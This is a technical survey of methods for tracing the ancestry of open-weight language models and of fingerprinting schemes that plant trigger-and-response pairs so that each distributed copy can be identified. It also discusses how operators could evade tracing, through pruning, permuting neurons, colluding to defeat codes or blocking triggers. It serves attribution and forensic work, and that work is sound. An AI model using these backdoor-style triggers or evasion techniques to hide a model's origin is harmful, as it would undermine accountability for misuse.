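Li and colleagues prove that the child's score is higher than the parent's exactly when ρ < λ/2, provided that both updates are nonzero and do not lie along the same line. So when they don't know which of two models is the parent and which is the child, they choose the one with the lower score as the parent.

For two unrelated updates of equal size, ρ = 0 and λ = 1. The score is 0 when measured from the parent and 1/√2, or about 0.71, when measured from the child. The three models form a triangle with a right angle at the parent and 45° at each child, and the scores are the cosines of these angles.

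The condition also follows from the triangle. The larger of two angles faces the longer side, so the parent has the larger angle, and so the lower score, whenever the child is further from the witness than the parent is. For a single weight matrix, the rule amounts to choosing the model closer to the witness. The full method scores each matrix separately and averages the results. A second version compares only the 16 main directions of each change, found by singular value decomposition (SVD).

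### When the rule picks the wrong parent

The rule can fail when a small update is compared with a large one. Suppose the child's update is a tenth the size of the witness's (λ = 0.1) and the cosine between them is ρ = 0.1, which is above λ/2 = 0.05. The parent's score is 0.1 and the child's is (0.1 − 0.1)/√0.99 = 0, so the rule wrongly identifies the child as the parent. This happens because the child's update moves it slightly closer to the witness, to a distance of 0.995 units, compared with 1 unit for the parent.

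With one witness, Li and colleagues' cosine test got 73 of 1,542 decisions wrong, all in cases that violated the condition. In one case, the witness had changed GPT-2 about 406 times as much as the child had. At that ratio, a cosine of 0.0012 is enough to violate the condition, and the actual cosine was 0.0028. In another case, two derivatives of Google's Gemma from the same institute had updates of similar size with a cosine of 0.58.

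The first kind of failure matters for misuse cases because an operator who only wants to remove a model's refusals may change the model very little. Using more witnesses helps. When Li and colleagues averaged the scores over every available witness, the cosine version identified the parent in 99.4% of pairs and the SVD version in all of them.

### Results on public models

The main test used 176 language model checkpoints from 16 families, each with a base model and 7 to 14 descendants. The table compares Witness Overlap, using one witness per pair, with simpler methods that Li and colleagues ran on the same models. Guessing would find the base model in one or two families and order half of the pairs correctly.

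| Method | Families in which it found the base model | Parent-child pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Witness Overlap, cosine | 15 of 16 | 95.3% |
| Witness Overlap, SVD | 16 of 16 | 93.5% |
| Smallest average distance to the other models | 13 of 16 | Not tested |
| Smallest weights overall | 3 of 16 | 76.9% |
| MoTHer, an earlier method described below | 3 of 16 | 74.4% |

In each of these pairs, the parent is the family's base model, which an investigator would usually know already. Ordering two derivatives is harder. Li and colleagues tested this on five chains they made themselves, fine-tuning each base model on exam questions, then on conversations, then on biomedical questions. Given the base, their method ordered all five chains correctly, though each had only three fine-tuned models.

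An investigator also needs to know whether two derivatives are parent and child rather than siblings. A parent and child should give one low score and one high score, while two siblings should give two high scores. Witness Overlap separated the two kinds of pair with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on each kind) of 82.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

That error rate becomes a serious problem in large families, where sibling pairs far outnumber parent-child pairs. A base model with ten direct children gives ten parent-child pairs and 45 sibling pairs. If the test labels 82.4% of each kind correctly, it will identify about eight of the parent-child pairs and mislabel about eight sibling pairs as parent and child. With 1,000 children, more than 99% of the pairs it labels as parent and child would be siblings.

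Some of the apparent errors may come from mistakes in the reference labels. Li and colleagues took the family relationships from Hugging Face's model cards and listings, which are incomplete and unverified. For example, they treated OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT and OpenThinker-Agent-v1 as separate children of Qwen3-8B. The names suggest that one is a later stage of the other, and their updates have a cosine similarity of 0.9985. If they are in fact parent and child, identifying them correctly would be scored as an error.

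Common alterations to the suspect model did not hide its place in the family. Li and colleagues rounded only the child's weights to 8 bits and still got 794 of 800 decisions right with one witness. Pruning half of the weights in GPT-2's children, one child at a time, lowered accuracy from 88% to 80% with one witness, but the method made no errors with all the witnesses. Pruning 30% of the weights in every descendant at once lowered the cosine version's accuracy to 18%, but an operator cannot prune other people's published models.

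Someone trying to hide a model's origin could rearrange its weights instead. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, note that reordering the neurons in a network's hidden layers moves the weights around without changing what the network does. Subtracting the base model would then pair weights that don't correspond. An investigator could try to match the neurons again, but Li and colleagues did not test their method against deliberate tampering.

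### Rebuilding a tree from distances and outliers

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) introduced MoTHer, which reconstructs a whole family tree at once. It first measures the distance between the weights of every pair of models. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of steps between the two models in the tree.

For models made with LoRA, MoTHer instead uses the rank of the difference between two models, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they differ. The difference between a parent and a model made from it with a rank-16 adapter has a rank of at most 16, but the difference between two such siblings can have a rank of up to 32. A low rank therefore suggests that one model was made directly from the other.

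The distance between two linked models cannot show which is the parent, so MoTHer infers this from how outliers in the weights change during training. Horwitz and colleagues found that outliers usually become more common during general pretraining and less common during specialised fine-tuning. They measure this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the weights' deviations from their mean, divided by the squared variance. Of two linked fine-tuned models, the one with the higher kurtosis should be the parent.

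The last step is to score each possible link by its distance, plus a penalty if the kurtosis is inconsistent with the link's direction. An algorithm then connects all the models into a tree with one root and one parent for every other model, choosing the links that give the lowest total score.

In an earlier version of the work, *On the Origin of Llamas* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024), MoTHer recovered the structure of a collection of 105 image-recognition models with 89% accuracy and correctly reconstructed a Llama 2 tree. MoTHer did much worse on Li and colleagues' 16 families. One reason may be that the kurtosis rule has to hold for every child. If each of ten children has an independent 74% chance of scoring below the base model, the base has the highest score only about 5% of the time.

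MoTHer also requires the user to specify whether each model came from general or specialised training, because the kurtosis rule reverses between the two. The type of training isn't always obvious. Horwitz and colleagues found that some later training of Stable Diffusion behaved like pretraining, although it started from an already trained model.

### Spectral fingerprints

Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into directions and the strength of each one. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen and colleagues use both to compare models. Their coarse measure, Trace, combines each layer's strengths into one number and compares how that number changes across the layers of two models. Their finer measure, subspace alignment, compares the models' main directions.

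Models with a common base get Trace scores very close to 1. Pairs from one series that differed in size, such as Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, scored at most 0.930, and Trace was less reliable at distinguishing them from unrelated models (AUROC 0.85). The evidence comes from 57 different pairs, because half of the more than 110 pairs tested were copies of the other half with slight random noise added.

The finer measure changes with the amount of training. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of an instruction dataset, the fine-tuned model scored 0.976 against the original. Training on the whole dataset lowered the score to 0.889. The training method also affected which parts of the network changed. PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, mainly changed part of the attention layers, while another method, RAFT, had more effect on the feed-forward layers.

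Siblings can still get nearly the same score. Three versions of Tülu 3 from successive training stages scored 0.783, 0.783 and 0.787 against Llama 3.1 8B. Three reasoning models made from Qwen3-14B, two by supervised fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning, scored between 0.356 and 0.360. Compression can also produce the same score as training. Rounding Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits, without further training, gave 0.357.

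### Reconstructing the path of fine-tuning

In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) reconstruct lineage trees without using the models' weights. Their method, TRACE (unrelated to Chen and colleagues' Trace), needs a service that reports the probability a model gives to each word of a supplied text. The paper is useful here because they also tried to reconstruct the same trees from distances between the models' weights.

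Fine-tuning a model on a task makes it assign higher probabilities to that task's examples, and its children tend to inherit the increase. For each possible parent f and child m, TRACE calculates how much better m fits each task than f does. The true parent should differ from the child on only one task, the one used in the last round of training. The main version, TRACE-Edge, therefore scores a possible link as

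s(f → m) = largest gain − max(second-largest gain, size of the largest loss).

Suppose somebody trains a base model on mathematics and then on translation. Compared with its true parent, the mathematics model, the final model might gain 0.8 on translation and nothing elsewhere, which gives a score of 0.8. Compared with the base model, it might gain 0.8 on translation and 0.7 on mathematics, which gives a score of 0.1. A sibling trained on mathematics and then summarisation would fit summarisation better than the final model does, and that difference would lower the sibling's score as a possible parent. TRACE-Edge then finds the tree with the highest total score.

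Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models, using three base models and seven tasks. TRACE-Edge found the right parent 74% of the time when it used the training examples, and 56% when it used other examples of the same tasks. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a seven-model tree. A version of Nikolić and colleagues' black-box comparison, adapted to build trees, scored 62% with the training examples and 51% with the other examples.

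With access to the weights, a simple distance-based method recovered every link in all 25 family trees. The links don't show which model was derived from which, but anyone who knows the base model can work this out by tracing the links outwards from it. Much of the difficulty in telling relatives apart therefore comes from not having the weights.

The trees were also unusually easy to reconstruct from weights or outputs, because every model was present, almost all the training used the same settings, and TRACE was given the base model's identity and a complete list of the tasks. A public family has missing members, and the makers of private derivatives have no reason to say what they trained on.

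### Merged and distilled models

MoTHer and TRACE both assume that each model has one parent, so neither can represent a merge correctly. Witness Overlap can place a merge below the base model that its parents share, and with one witness it did so about 96% to 97% of the time. Li and colleagues did not try to identify the parents.

Subtracting the base model's weights could identify a merge in a simple case. If somebody averages two derivatives of the same base, A and B, the merge's update (its difference from the base) is half of A's update plus half of B's. When those two updates are unrelated and equal in size, the merge's update has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. A model made by fine-tuning A further could have the same similarity to A's update, but it would contain all of that update. An investigator can estimate the share of A's update in a suspect model as ⟨u, u_A⟩/‖u_A‖²,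 where u is the suspect's update and u_A is A's. The estimate is 0.5 for the merge and 1 for the fine-tune.

This estimate works only if the investigator has both parent models and the maker merged them by plain averaging. Merging methods such as TIES discard or alter parts of each update, which would distort the estimate. Casper and colleagues list identifying merged ancestry and measuring each parent's contribution among the unsolved problems in tracing open models.

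A distilled model has none of its teacher's weights, so these comparisons reveal only the model it started from. Chen and colleagues' Trace, for example, gave a score of 0.999 when comparing one of DeepSeek's distilled models with its Qwen base.

### Searching a family or a whole platform

Comparing one suspect with a single family is practical. A family of 1,000 published derivatives with 8 billion weights each would take up about 16 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 16 gigabytes per model. The investigator would subtract the base from each derivative and compare the result with the suspect's update, making 1,000 comparisons in total. Li and colleagues' evaluation of 176 language models, which involved many more comparisons per model, took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

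Mapping every relationship takes much more computation. To find the base of a family with 15 members, Witness Overlap compares each model with every pair of the others, which requires 1,365 scores. A family with 1,001 members requires about 500 million. Sampling witnesses would reduce the number of scores, but Li and colleagues did not test families of that size.

Casper and colleagues say that mapping Hugging Face with current methods would require millions of comparisons between models. Comparing every pair among 2.9 million models would take about 4 trillion, though differences in architecture rule out most pairs. The map would also need constant updating. In 2025, when Horwitz and colleagues proposed an atlas of all public models, Hugging Face was gaining more than 100,000 models a month, and fewer than 30% of its models had a parent listed.

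Even a complete map of public models would leave out the private ones held by companies, laboratories and criminals. Suppose a private model descends from A, and the suspect service runs a further fine-tune of that private model. The search would correctly place the service's model below A. But A's maker may have had nothing to do with either later model, and the map would not show who made the private one.

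### Identical copies of one checkpoint

If the search finds the exact checkpoint, the result, like a hash match, applies to everyone who has that file. The copies have identical weights, so every weight-based score is the same for all of them. The same is true if two people separately compress the model with the same method, provided it always rounds the weights in the same way.

Models uploaded under different names can come very close to this. Li and colleagues' list of errors includes three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B from three accounts. Their updates have the same size to two decimal places and cosine similarities between 0.9999 and 1.0000. The uploaders may have followed the same tutorial, or one may have reposted another's work. If a criminal service ran one of these models, small differences in the files might show which upload it came from, but not which downloader was running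 the service.

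## How codes can give every copy its own identifier

Copy identifiers let a distributor tell apart recipients whose files would otherwise be identical. Computer scientists have worked on them since the 1990s, at first for films, music and software. Much of the mathematics also applies to AI models, although some of its assumptions fit models less well.

### What a unique identifier has to achieve

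| Requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Enough distinct values | Two copies get the same identifier |
| A mark made when a copy branches off, or later | Siblings inherit the same mark from their parent |
| Survival of later changes | Fine-tuning or compression erases the identifier |
| A child's mark that adds to its parent's | The child's maker overwrites the evidence of its ancestry |
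| Readability from outputs | An investigator who can only send prompts cannot use it |
| No harm to performance | Developers refuse to add the mark, or users prefer an unmarked model |
| A bounded false accusation rate | The test names an innocent recipient |
| Resistance to collusion | Recipients combine their copies to hide their marks or imitate someone else's |
| Protection against forgery | An outsider claims a model they did not make, or the issuer frames a recipient |

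Two papers give similar lists of the properties a trigger-and-response fingerprint should have. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) lists six, and *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) lists five. One of the six is that a trigger should look like an ordinary question, because an operator can program a service to reject strange ones. Nasery and colleagues use "uniqueness" to mean only that an unmarked model is unlikely to give the planted response. Neither list requires a child model's mark to leave its parent's mark intact.

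Moulin (2008) argues in *Universal Fingerprinting* that the distributor should, for legal reasons, specify a maximum false accusation rate. The test must also be able to name nobody, because a suspect model may be unrelated to the marked copies, and a test that always picks the closest match would then accuse an innocent recipient. Whether the maximum rate applies to each recipient or to the whole list also matters, because small risks add up across many recipients, just as they do across many sibling models.

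### A family prefix and an individual suffix

A simple identifier could have two parts. The base model's developer embeds a family prefix before release, and every derivative inherits it. Whoever makes or hands out a particular copy then adds a suffix that none of its siblings has. With a 4-bit prefix and 3-bit suffixes, part of a family might look like this:

| Model | Identifier |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0110 |
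| Child A | 0110 101 |
| Child B | 0110 010 |
| First child of A | 0110 101 011 |
| Second child of A | 0110 101 110 |
| Child of B | 0110 010 011 |

An investigator who reads 0110 101 011 learns the family, the branch and the individual model. The last suffix alone would not identify the model, because B's child has the same one.

If the prefix has a bits and each suffix has b bits, a model g generations below the base has an identifier of a + gb bits. A 10-bit prefix is enough for 1,024 families, and a 20-bit suffix is enough for about a million children of one parent. A child's identifier then has 30 bits and a grandchild's has 50. At 40 generations, roughly the depth of the longest chains on Hugging Face, the identifier would have 810 bits.

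By comparison, 22 bits are enough to number every model on the platform, but a central authority would have to issue those numbers and keep a separate record of each model's ancestry. The nested identifier is longer because it contains the ancestry, and it lets makers number the models they derive without consulting anyone else.

A maker can store a bit in a model by training the model to answer a trigger with one of two responses, one for 0 and one for 1. The maker of a grandchild would need new triggers for the new suffix, because retraining the parent's triggers would overwrite the parent's suffix. This training could also damage the older parts of the identifier by accident. If each round of training erases 10% of the remaining bits at random, a grandchild keeps 81% of the family prefix, 90% of its parent's suffix and all of its own. After ten rounds, 35% of the prefix would be left.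 Repeating each bit several times would help, but it would make the identifier even longer.

As with the LineageMark scheme, the recorded path stops at the last maker who takes part. If someone fine-tunes A without adding a suffix, the new model still has A's identifier, 0110 101.

### How colluders defeat a serial number

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) explains collusion with the example of a distributor who sends a film to several reviewers before its release. The distributor could make two slightly different versions, labelled 0 and 1, of each of six scenes and give each reviewer a different combination, which serves as that reviewer's codeword. If one reviewer leaks the film, the distributor can read the codeword and identify who leaked it.

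Now suppose Ana's codeword is 011010 and Ben's is 001110. When they compare their copies, they find differences in the second and fourth scenes. By choosing between their versions of those scenes, they can make four films: their two originals and two new ones, with codewords 011110 and 001010. If Carla's codeword is 001010, Ana and Ben can leak a film that would be traced to Carla.

Boneh and Shaw (1998), in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, studied how to choose codewords that prevent this. They assumed that colluders can change the mark only where their copies differ, because they cannot find it anywhere else. This is now called the marking assumption. Ana and Ben both have a 1 in the third position, so any film they make must also have a 1 there. A fingerprinting code is a set of codewords with a tracing method that uses the positions colluders cannot change to identify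 a colluder.

Even a perfect code can be guaranteed to identify only one member of a coalition because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, the colluders can always leak one member's copy unaltered, and that copy contains no evidence about the others. *Dynamic Traitor Tracing for Arbitrary Alphabets* (Laarhoven, Oosterwijk and Doumen, 2012) describes an exception for live broadcasts. A pay-TV company can change the marks during the broadcast and disconnect each pirate it identifies, until it has caught them all. A developer can't change the marks in a file of weights after handing it out.

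### The Tardos code

Boneh and Shaw's code was a breakthrough, but its length grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of colluders. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, introduced a code whose length grows only with the square of that number, and proved that no code can be shorter by more than a constant factor at reasonable error rates.

Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues (2006), in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, describe how it works. For each position i, the distributor secretly draws a probability p_i, usually close to 0 or 1. Each copy then gets a 1 in that position with probability p_i and a 0 otherwise. When a leaked copy appears, the distributor calculates a score for every recipient by looking at the positions where the leaked copy has a 1. At each of these positions, the recipient's score changes by

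+√((1 − p_i)/p_i) if the recipient's codeword also has a 1, or

−√(p_i/(1 − p_i)) if it has a 0.

Sharing a rare mark therefore counts for more than sharing a common one. When p_i is 0.1, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. When p_i is 0.9, a match adds a third of a point and a mismatch subtracts 3. The expected change for an innocent recipient is always zero; with p_i = 0.1, for example, it is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.

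Innocent recipients' scores therefore tend to stay near zero, while the colluders' combined score tends to rise as the code gets longer, whatever strategy they use. The distributor accuses everyone whose score exceeds a threshold.

Laarhoven and colleagues give the length of Tardos's original code as 100c²⌈ln(n/ε)⌉, where c is the largest number of colluders it must withstand, n is the number of copies and ε is the maximum probability of accusing any innocent recipient. The brackets mean rounding up. With ε at 1%, the formula gives these lengths:

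| Copies | Colluders | Positions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 120,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 190,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 480,000 |

Having a thousand times as many copies lengthens the code by 58%, but doubling the number of colluders makes it four times as long.

Later researchers found that much shorter codes work. Škorić and colleagues estimated that about a fifth of the original length is enough for typical error rates. Part of that reduction comes from letting the test miss colluders more often. This suits a film distributor, who can collect evidence from many leaked films, but a developer whose model leaks once has only one codeword to examine. Laarhoven and colleagues report that, for large coalitions, a length of 2 ln(2) c² ln(n/ε) is both necessary and sufficient. For 1,000 copies and ten colluders, that is about 1,600 positions, though the formula may be inaccurate for a coalition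 that small.

Models have room for longer codes than films do. Škorić and colleagues estimate that a typical video system can hold about seven bits a minute, or 840 bits in a two-hour film. Nasery and colleagues embedded 24,576 trigger-and-response pairs in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B. If each pair stored one bit, with its presence representing a 1 and its absence a 0, the original code for ten colluders would not fit, but the shorter ones would.

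### Where models differ from films

Fine-tuning can break the marking assumption. It may erase a trigger that every colluder's copy contains, even if none of the colluders knows the trigger exists. Cohen and colleagues note that the Tardos code does not withstand such erasures when an adversary chooses them. A later code based on it does, as long as the adversary erases no more than a fraction δ of the positions. Its length is

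L = O(λ(c log c)² log n / (1 − δ)),

where λ sets the level of security and O(…) means that the length grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. If half the positions may disappear, the code must be twice as long as it would be without erasures. The constant of proportionality is also very large, so the formula shows how the length grows but does not guarantee that the code would fit in a real model.

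When a coalition is too large for a code to identify an individual member, the code may still identify a group. *Two-Level Fingerprinting Codes* (Anthapadmanabhan and Barg, 2009) describes a code for recipients who are divided into groups, such as by region. If the coalition is below a certain size, the code identifies one guilty recipient. If it is larger, up to a second limit, the code identifies only a group that contains one. A model developer could use the same idea to trace a leak at least to one reseller's customers. The code resembles the prefix and suffix described above, but it has only two levels and one distributor assigns all the marks, whereas a model family can have many generations and many makers.

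Cohen and colleagues use fingerprinting codes to trace generated text to a user's account. The provider of a hosted model keeps two secret watermarking keys for each position in the code, one for 0 and one for 1. It watermarks each user's text with the keys that match the digits of that user's codeword, so a code with 1,600 positions needs 3,200 keys. An investigator who gives the provider enough of the text can learn whose account it came from, without sending the model any prompts. But the method does not suit downloaded weights, because the provider has to control how the text is generated.

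Researchers have also adapted Tardos codes to neural networks, as in a 2023 paper that *BlackCATT* (2026) cites. *BlackCATT* addresses collusion in federated learning, where several participants train a model together and each has access to it.

### Giving each trigger to a random set of copies

Nasery and colleagues propose a simpler scheme for language models. The developer adds each of M trigger-and-response pairs to each of N copies with probability p. Each choice is independent of the others, so the developer can release copies one at a time.

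To identify a suspect model, the developer sends it all M triggers. Each time the model gives the planted response, every copy assigned that trigger-response pair gets one point. The developer then names the copy with the most points.

If M = 2,048 and p = 0.243, a suspect that is an unaltered copy contains about Mp = 2,048 × 0.243 ≈ 498 of the pairs. It responds to all of them, so it gets about 498 points. Any other copy contains each of those pairs with probability 0.243, so it gets about Mp² ≈ 121 points. Nasery and colleagues write these expected scores as Np and Np², but the formulas should use M, the number of triggers, because N is their symbol for the number of copies.

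Chance is very unlikely to close this gap. The other copies' scores have a standard deviation of about 10, so the highest of the 2,047 would typically be around 155. If later training erased four-fifths of the true copy's triggers at random, it would still stand out, with a score of about 100 against an average of about 24 for the others.

In a simple case, the developer also doesn't need to use every trigger. Nasery and colleagues warn that testing a trigger may reveal it and let operators block it, so their worst-case assumption is that each trigger works only once. Testing 200 randomly chosen triggers would give the true copy about 49 points and the others about 12, leaving more than 1,800 triggers for later investigations.

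As defined, the scheme always names somebody, which conflicts with Moulin's requirement. Nasery and colleagues chose planted responses that the unmarked model would give with an average probability of 1.4%. If that model answered all 2,048 triggers by sampling, it would give about 29 planted responses by chance. A typical copy would get about seven points from these, and the scheme would wrongly identify the copy with the highest score as the source. The developer could avoid this by requiring a minimum score of, say, 50.

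### What the scheme guarantees against colluders

Suppose K recipients run their copies side by side and compare the answers. When the answers differ, they can give the most common one or the least common one, or refuse to answer. If every copy had entirely different triggers, the colluders would see a disagreement at each trigger and could avoid responding to any of them.

Random assignment prevents this because some triggers are in every colluder's copy. Nasery and colleagues assume that if all the copies give the same answer, the coalition must give it too. This is the marking assumption applied to a model's answers. With the numbers above, three colluders share Mp³ ≈ 29 triggers. If they respond only to these, each colluder gets 29 points and an innocent recipient gets about seven.

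Colluders are harder to identify in the worst case. Nasery and colleagues show that a coalition can sometimes reduce its chance of being identified by also responding to triggers that only one member has, because this gives points to innocent recipients too. In their test with 2,048 copies and three colluders, the scheme still identified a colluder almost every time once M exceeded 2,048.

They also prove a general bound. The proof needs about 2K ln(2N/δ) triggers that all K colluders share, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. It sets p = 1/(2K), so a given trigger is in all K copies with probability 1/(2K)^K. The number of triggers needed is therefore

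M = O(2^K K^(K+1) log(N/δ)).

With that many triggers, the scheme identifies at least one member of the coalition with probability at least 1 − δ, but it is not guaranteed to identify the others. M depends little on the number of copies but grows very quickly with the number of colluders. The factor 2^K K^(K+1) is 32 for two colluders, 648 for three and 16,384 for four. For large coalitions, the Tardos code is much shorter because its length grows only with the square of the number of colluders.

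Nasery and colleagues argue that large coalitions are unlikely because running K models for every request takes K times as much compute as running one. That is reasonable for a service that compares answers, but recipients who merged their copies into a single model would not need the extra compute. Nasery and colleagues also leave the combination of collusion and fine-tuning for future work, though fine-tuning could remove some of the shared triggers that the guarantee depends on.

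### Preventing forged claims

An identifier is weak evidence if somebody can invent it afterwards. A false claimant could find unusual answers that a model happens to give and claim to have planted them. Chain & Hash, a method by Russinovich and colleagues, makes this harder by not letting the owner choose the responses freely.

The owner writes a set Q of k questions and a set R of 256 possible responses, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question q_i, a computer calculates

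H_i = Hash(q_i ∥ Q ∥ R),

where ∥ means joining the texts together. The remainder when H_i is divided by 256 determines which response goes with the question. The owner then fine-tunes the model to give those responses. Every hash depends on all the questions, so changing one question changes the required responses to the others as well.

To prove ownership, the owner reveals Q, R and the hash function. Anyone can then recalculate the responses and ask the suspect model the questions. The chance that an invented set of k questions happens to fit the model's answers is at most (1/256)^k, or less than one in a septillion (10²⁴) for ten questions.

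The actual test is more lenient, accepting two correct answers out of ten, because fine-tuning may have erased some responses. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unmarked model gives a required response one time in 1,000, and calculate a false positive rate of about 0.0045%. This is low for a single set of questions that the owner fixed in advance, but a dishonest claimant who kept trying new sets would find one that passed about once in every 22,000 attempts. The evidence is therefore much stronger if the owner can show that the questions existed before the dispute.

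Several people can make valid claims to the same model. In an example from Russinovich and colleagues, a developer, P, publishes a model, A₀ fine-tunes it into M₀, and A₁ fine-tunes M₀ into M₁. Both P and A₀ may find their fingerprints in M₁. P can settle the dispute by showing that its fingerprint was already in M₀. This establishes the order of the two claims but does not distinguish M₁ from M₀. A₁ would have had to add its own fingerprint to make the two models distinguishable. Russinovich and colleagues show that even someone who distributes only a LoRA adapter can add one.

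To resist collusion, they make every pair of copies share at least two fingerprints. They calculate that N copies then need at least N(N − 1) fingerprints, or 999,000 for 1,000 copies. Nasery and colleagues' random assignment needs far fewer fingerprints when only a few copies collude. It could be combined with Chain & Hash, which Russinovich and colleagues say developers can use on top of other fingerprinting methods. The hash could determine the responses, while random assignment determined which copies received each fingerprint.

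### When recipients do not trust the issuer

Chain & Hash offers no protection against a dishonest issuer. A developer that puts a different mark in each copy knows all the marks, so it could make another copy with one customer's mark, leak it and blame the customer. An employee with access to the marked copies could do the same. Even if the customer is guilty, the mark alone does not prove to a court that the customer, rather than the developer, leaked the copy.

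In asymmetric fingerprinting, only the buyer knows the marked copy, so the merchant cannot frame the buyer, as Camenisch explains in *Efficient Anonymous Fingerprinting with Group Signatures*. The merchant supplies the content through a cryptographic protocol without learning which version the buyer receives. If the merchant later finds an illegal copy, it can extract information that it could not have had before and use this to identify the buyer. *Protocols for collusion-secure asymmetric fingerprinting* (1997) describes an extension meant to trace at least one member of a coalition of c buyers.

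The merchant also needs to prove the charge to an arbiter. In some of these schemes, the accused buyer has to take part in the trial to deny it. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi (2000) remove this requirement in *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-Repudiation*, so the merchant's evidence alone is enough to convince the arbiter. Their scheme also lets buyers remain anonymous unless they redistribute what they bought.

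These protocols can require the two sides to exchange much more data than the file contains. *Communication optimal Tardos based asymmetric fingerprinting* measures this with a rate, the size of the file divided by the total amount of data transmitted. For a 16-gigabyte model, a rate of 0.1 would mean exchanging 160 gigabytes. The paper presents a scheme whose rate approaches 1 for large files, which would bring the total close to 16 gigabytes.

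Adding the mark is the greater difficulty. These protocols were designed for data such as films, where the merchant can prepare alternative versions of each part and the buyer can receive one without revealing which. A developer normally adds a trigger by fine-tuning the whole model, so it has the marked copy, which asymmetric fingerprinting is supposed to keep secret from it. To use the method, the developer would need either marks it could prepare as interchangeable pieces of the weights or a way to train the model without seeing the result.

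## Trials that put a different mark in every distributed copy

Tracing codes work only if a developer can put many marks in a model and give each recipient a different selection of them. Researchers have tried this on language models and image generators, usually by training once and then assembling each copy in seconds. The best methods picked out the right copy among thousands. But they all require someone to prepare every copy and know who received it.

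### How many triggers fit in one model

Nasery and colleagues could put 24,576 trigger-and-response pairs in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B largely because of how they chose the responses. To make each trigger, they pick a common word and have a model write an ordinary English sentence that starts with it. A random response to such a sentence would be so unnatural that learning thousands of them would damage the model's other abilities. The most likely response would not work as a mark, because unmarked models would give it too.

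They therefore choose a response that is sensible but uncommon, using a method they call Perinucleus sampling. They rank the possible next tokens by probability, go down the list until the probabilities add up to at least 80%, and pick one of the next three tokens at random. Suppose the unmarked model would continue a trigger with "and" 50% of the time, "to" 20%, "the" 12%, "we" 5%, "there" 3% and "every" 2%. The first three add up to 82%, so the planted response will be "we", "there" or "every".

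The random choice also limits false matches. An unmarked model has at most a one in three chance of giving the token that the developer happened to pick. If the developer tests M triggers and requires m matches, the probability of wrongly claiming an unmarked model is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/3)²).

For 60 matches out of 100, this is less than one in a million.

Nasery and colleagues also protect the model during training by repeatedly averaging its weights with the original ones and mixing in text the original model generated. With all 24,576 pairs, the model's average score on six benchmarks fell only slightly. With an older design, which paired English sentences with random responses, performance fell significantly beyond 256 pairs.

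Many of the pairs also survived further training. After two passes through the Alpaca instruction dataset, 77% of the pairs still worked in a model that started with 1,024, and over 60% in one that started with 8,192. Even so, the larger set left far more working pairs, about 4,900 compared with about 790. Without the protective measures, 97% of the 1,024 pairs survived, but the benchmark average was 58.0 instead of 61.1.

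These experiments put all the pairs in a single copy. In the random-assignment scheme for 2,048 recipients, each copy needs only about 500 pairs, which a model has the capacity to hold. The scheme is difficult because the developer has to fine-tune each copy separately, in 2,048 training runs.

### Training once and assembling many copies

PPMoE, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids the repeated training. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The Qwen model in the trial has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. A PPMoE trigger makes the router send tokens to an expert it would otherwise rarely use.

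Each recipient gets a codeword. In the standard version, it has 16 positions, each holding one of four symbols (0, 1, 2 or 3). Each position has its own secret trigger and a separate reserved expert for each symbol. If the trigger for position 5 makes the router select the expert reserved for symbol 2, the fifth symbol of the codeword is 2.

The developer trains one small weight module, a LoRA adapter, for each symbol at each position. That makes 4 × 16 = 64 modules. To prepare a copy, the developer picks the module for the recipient's symbol at each position and adds all 16 to the base model's weights:

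W_copy = W_base + ΔW(1, w₁) + ΔW(2, w₂) + … + ΔW(16, w₁₆)

Here wᵢ is the recipient's symbol at position i, and ΔW(i, wᵢ) is the weight change in the matching module. A codeword that begins 2, 0, 3 uses module 2 for the first position, module 0 for the second and module 3 for the third. The 64 modules allow 4¹⁶ combinations, or about 4.3 billion. Liu and colleagues draw the codewords at random in the style of a Tardos code and reject duplicates.

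Modules that work separately can interfere with one another when combined in one model. Every second training step therefore switches on a full random codeword, so that each module learns to work alongside many combinations of the others. This increased the number of test copies that returned their complete codeword from 25 of 50 to all 50.

Training the modules for the two smallest models in the trial took 1.3 and 2.1 hours on one graphics processor. Making each new copy then took 0.6 or 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer.

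*Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler code of ones and zeros. The developer adds several small branches to a model and trains two versions of each, one that reacts to a trigger and one that does not. A recipient whose signature has a 1 in the third place gets the reacting version of the third branch, and a recipient with a 0 gets the other. Swapping the branches takes about four milliseconds per copy. The method works on image classifiers, image generators and language models. In a language model, each trigger produces a fixed answer such as "Yes."

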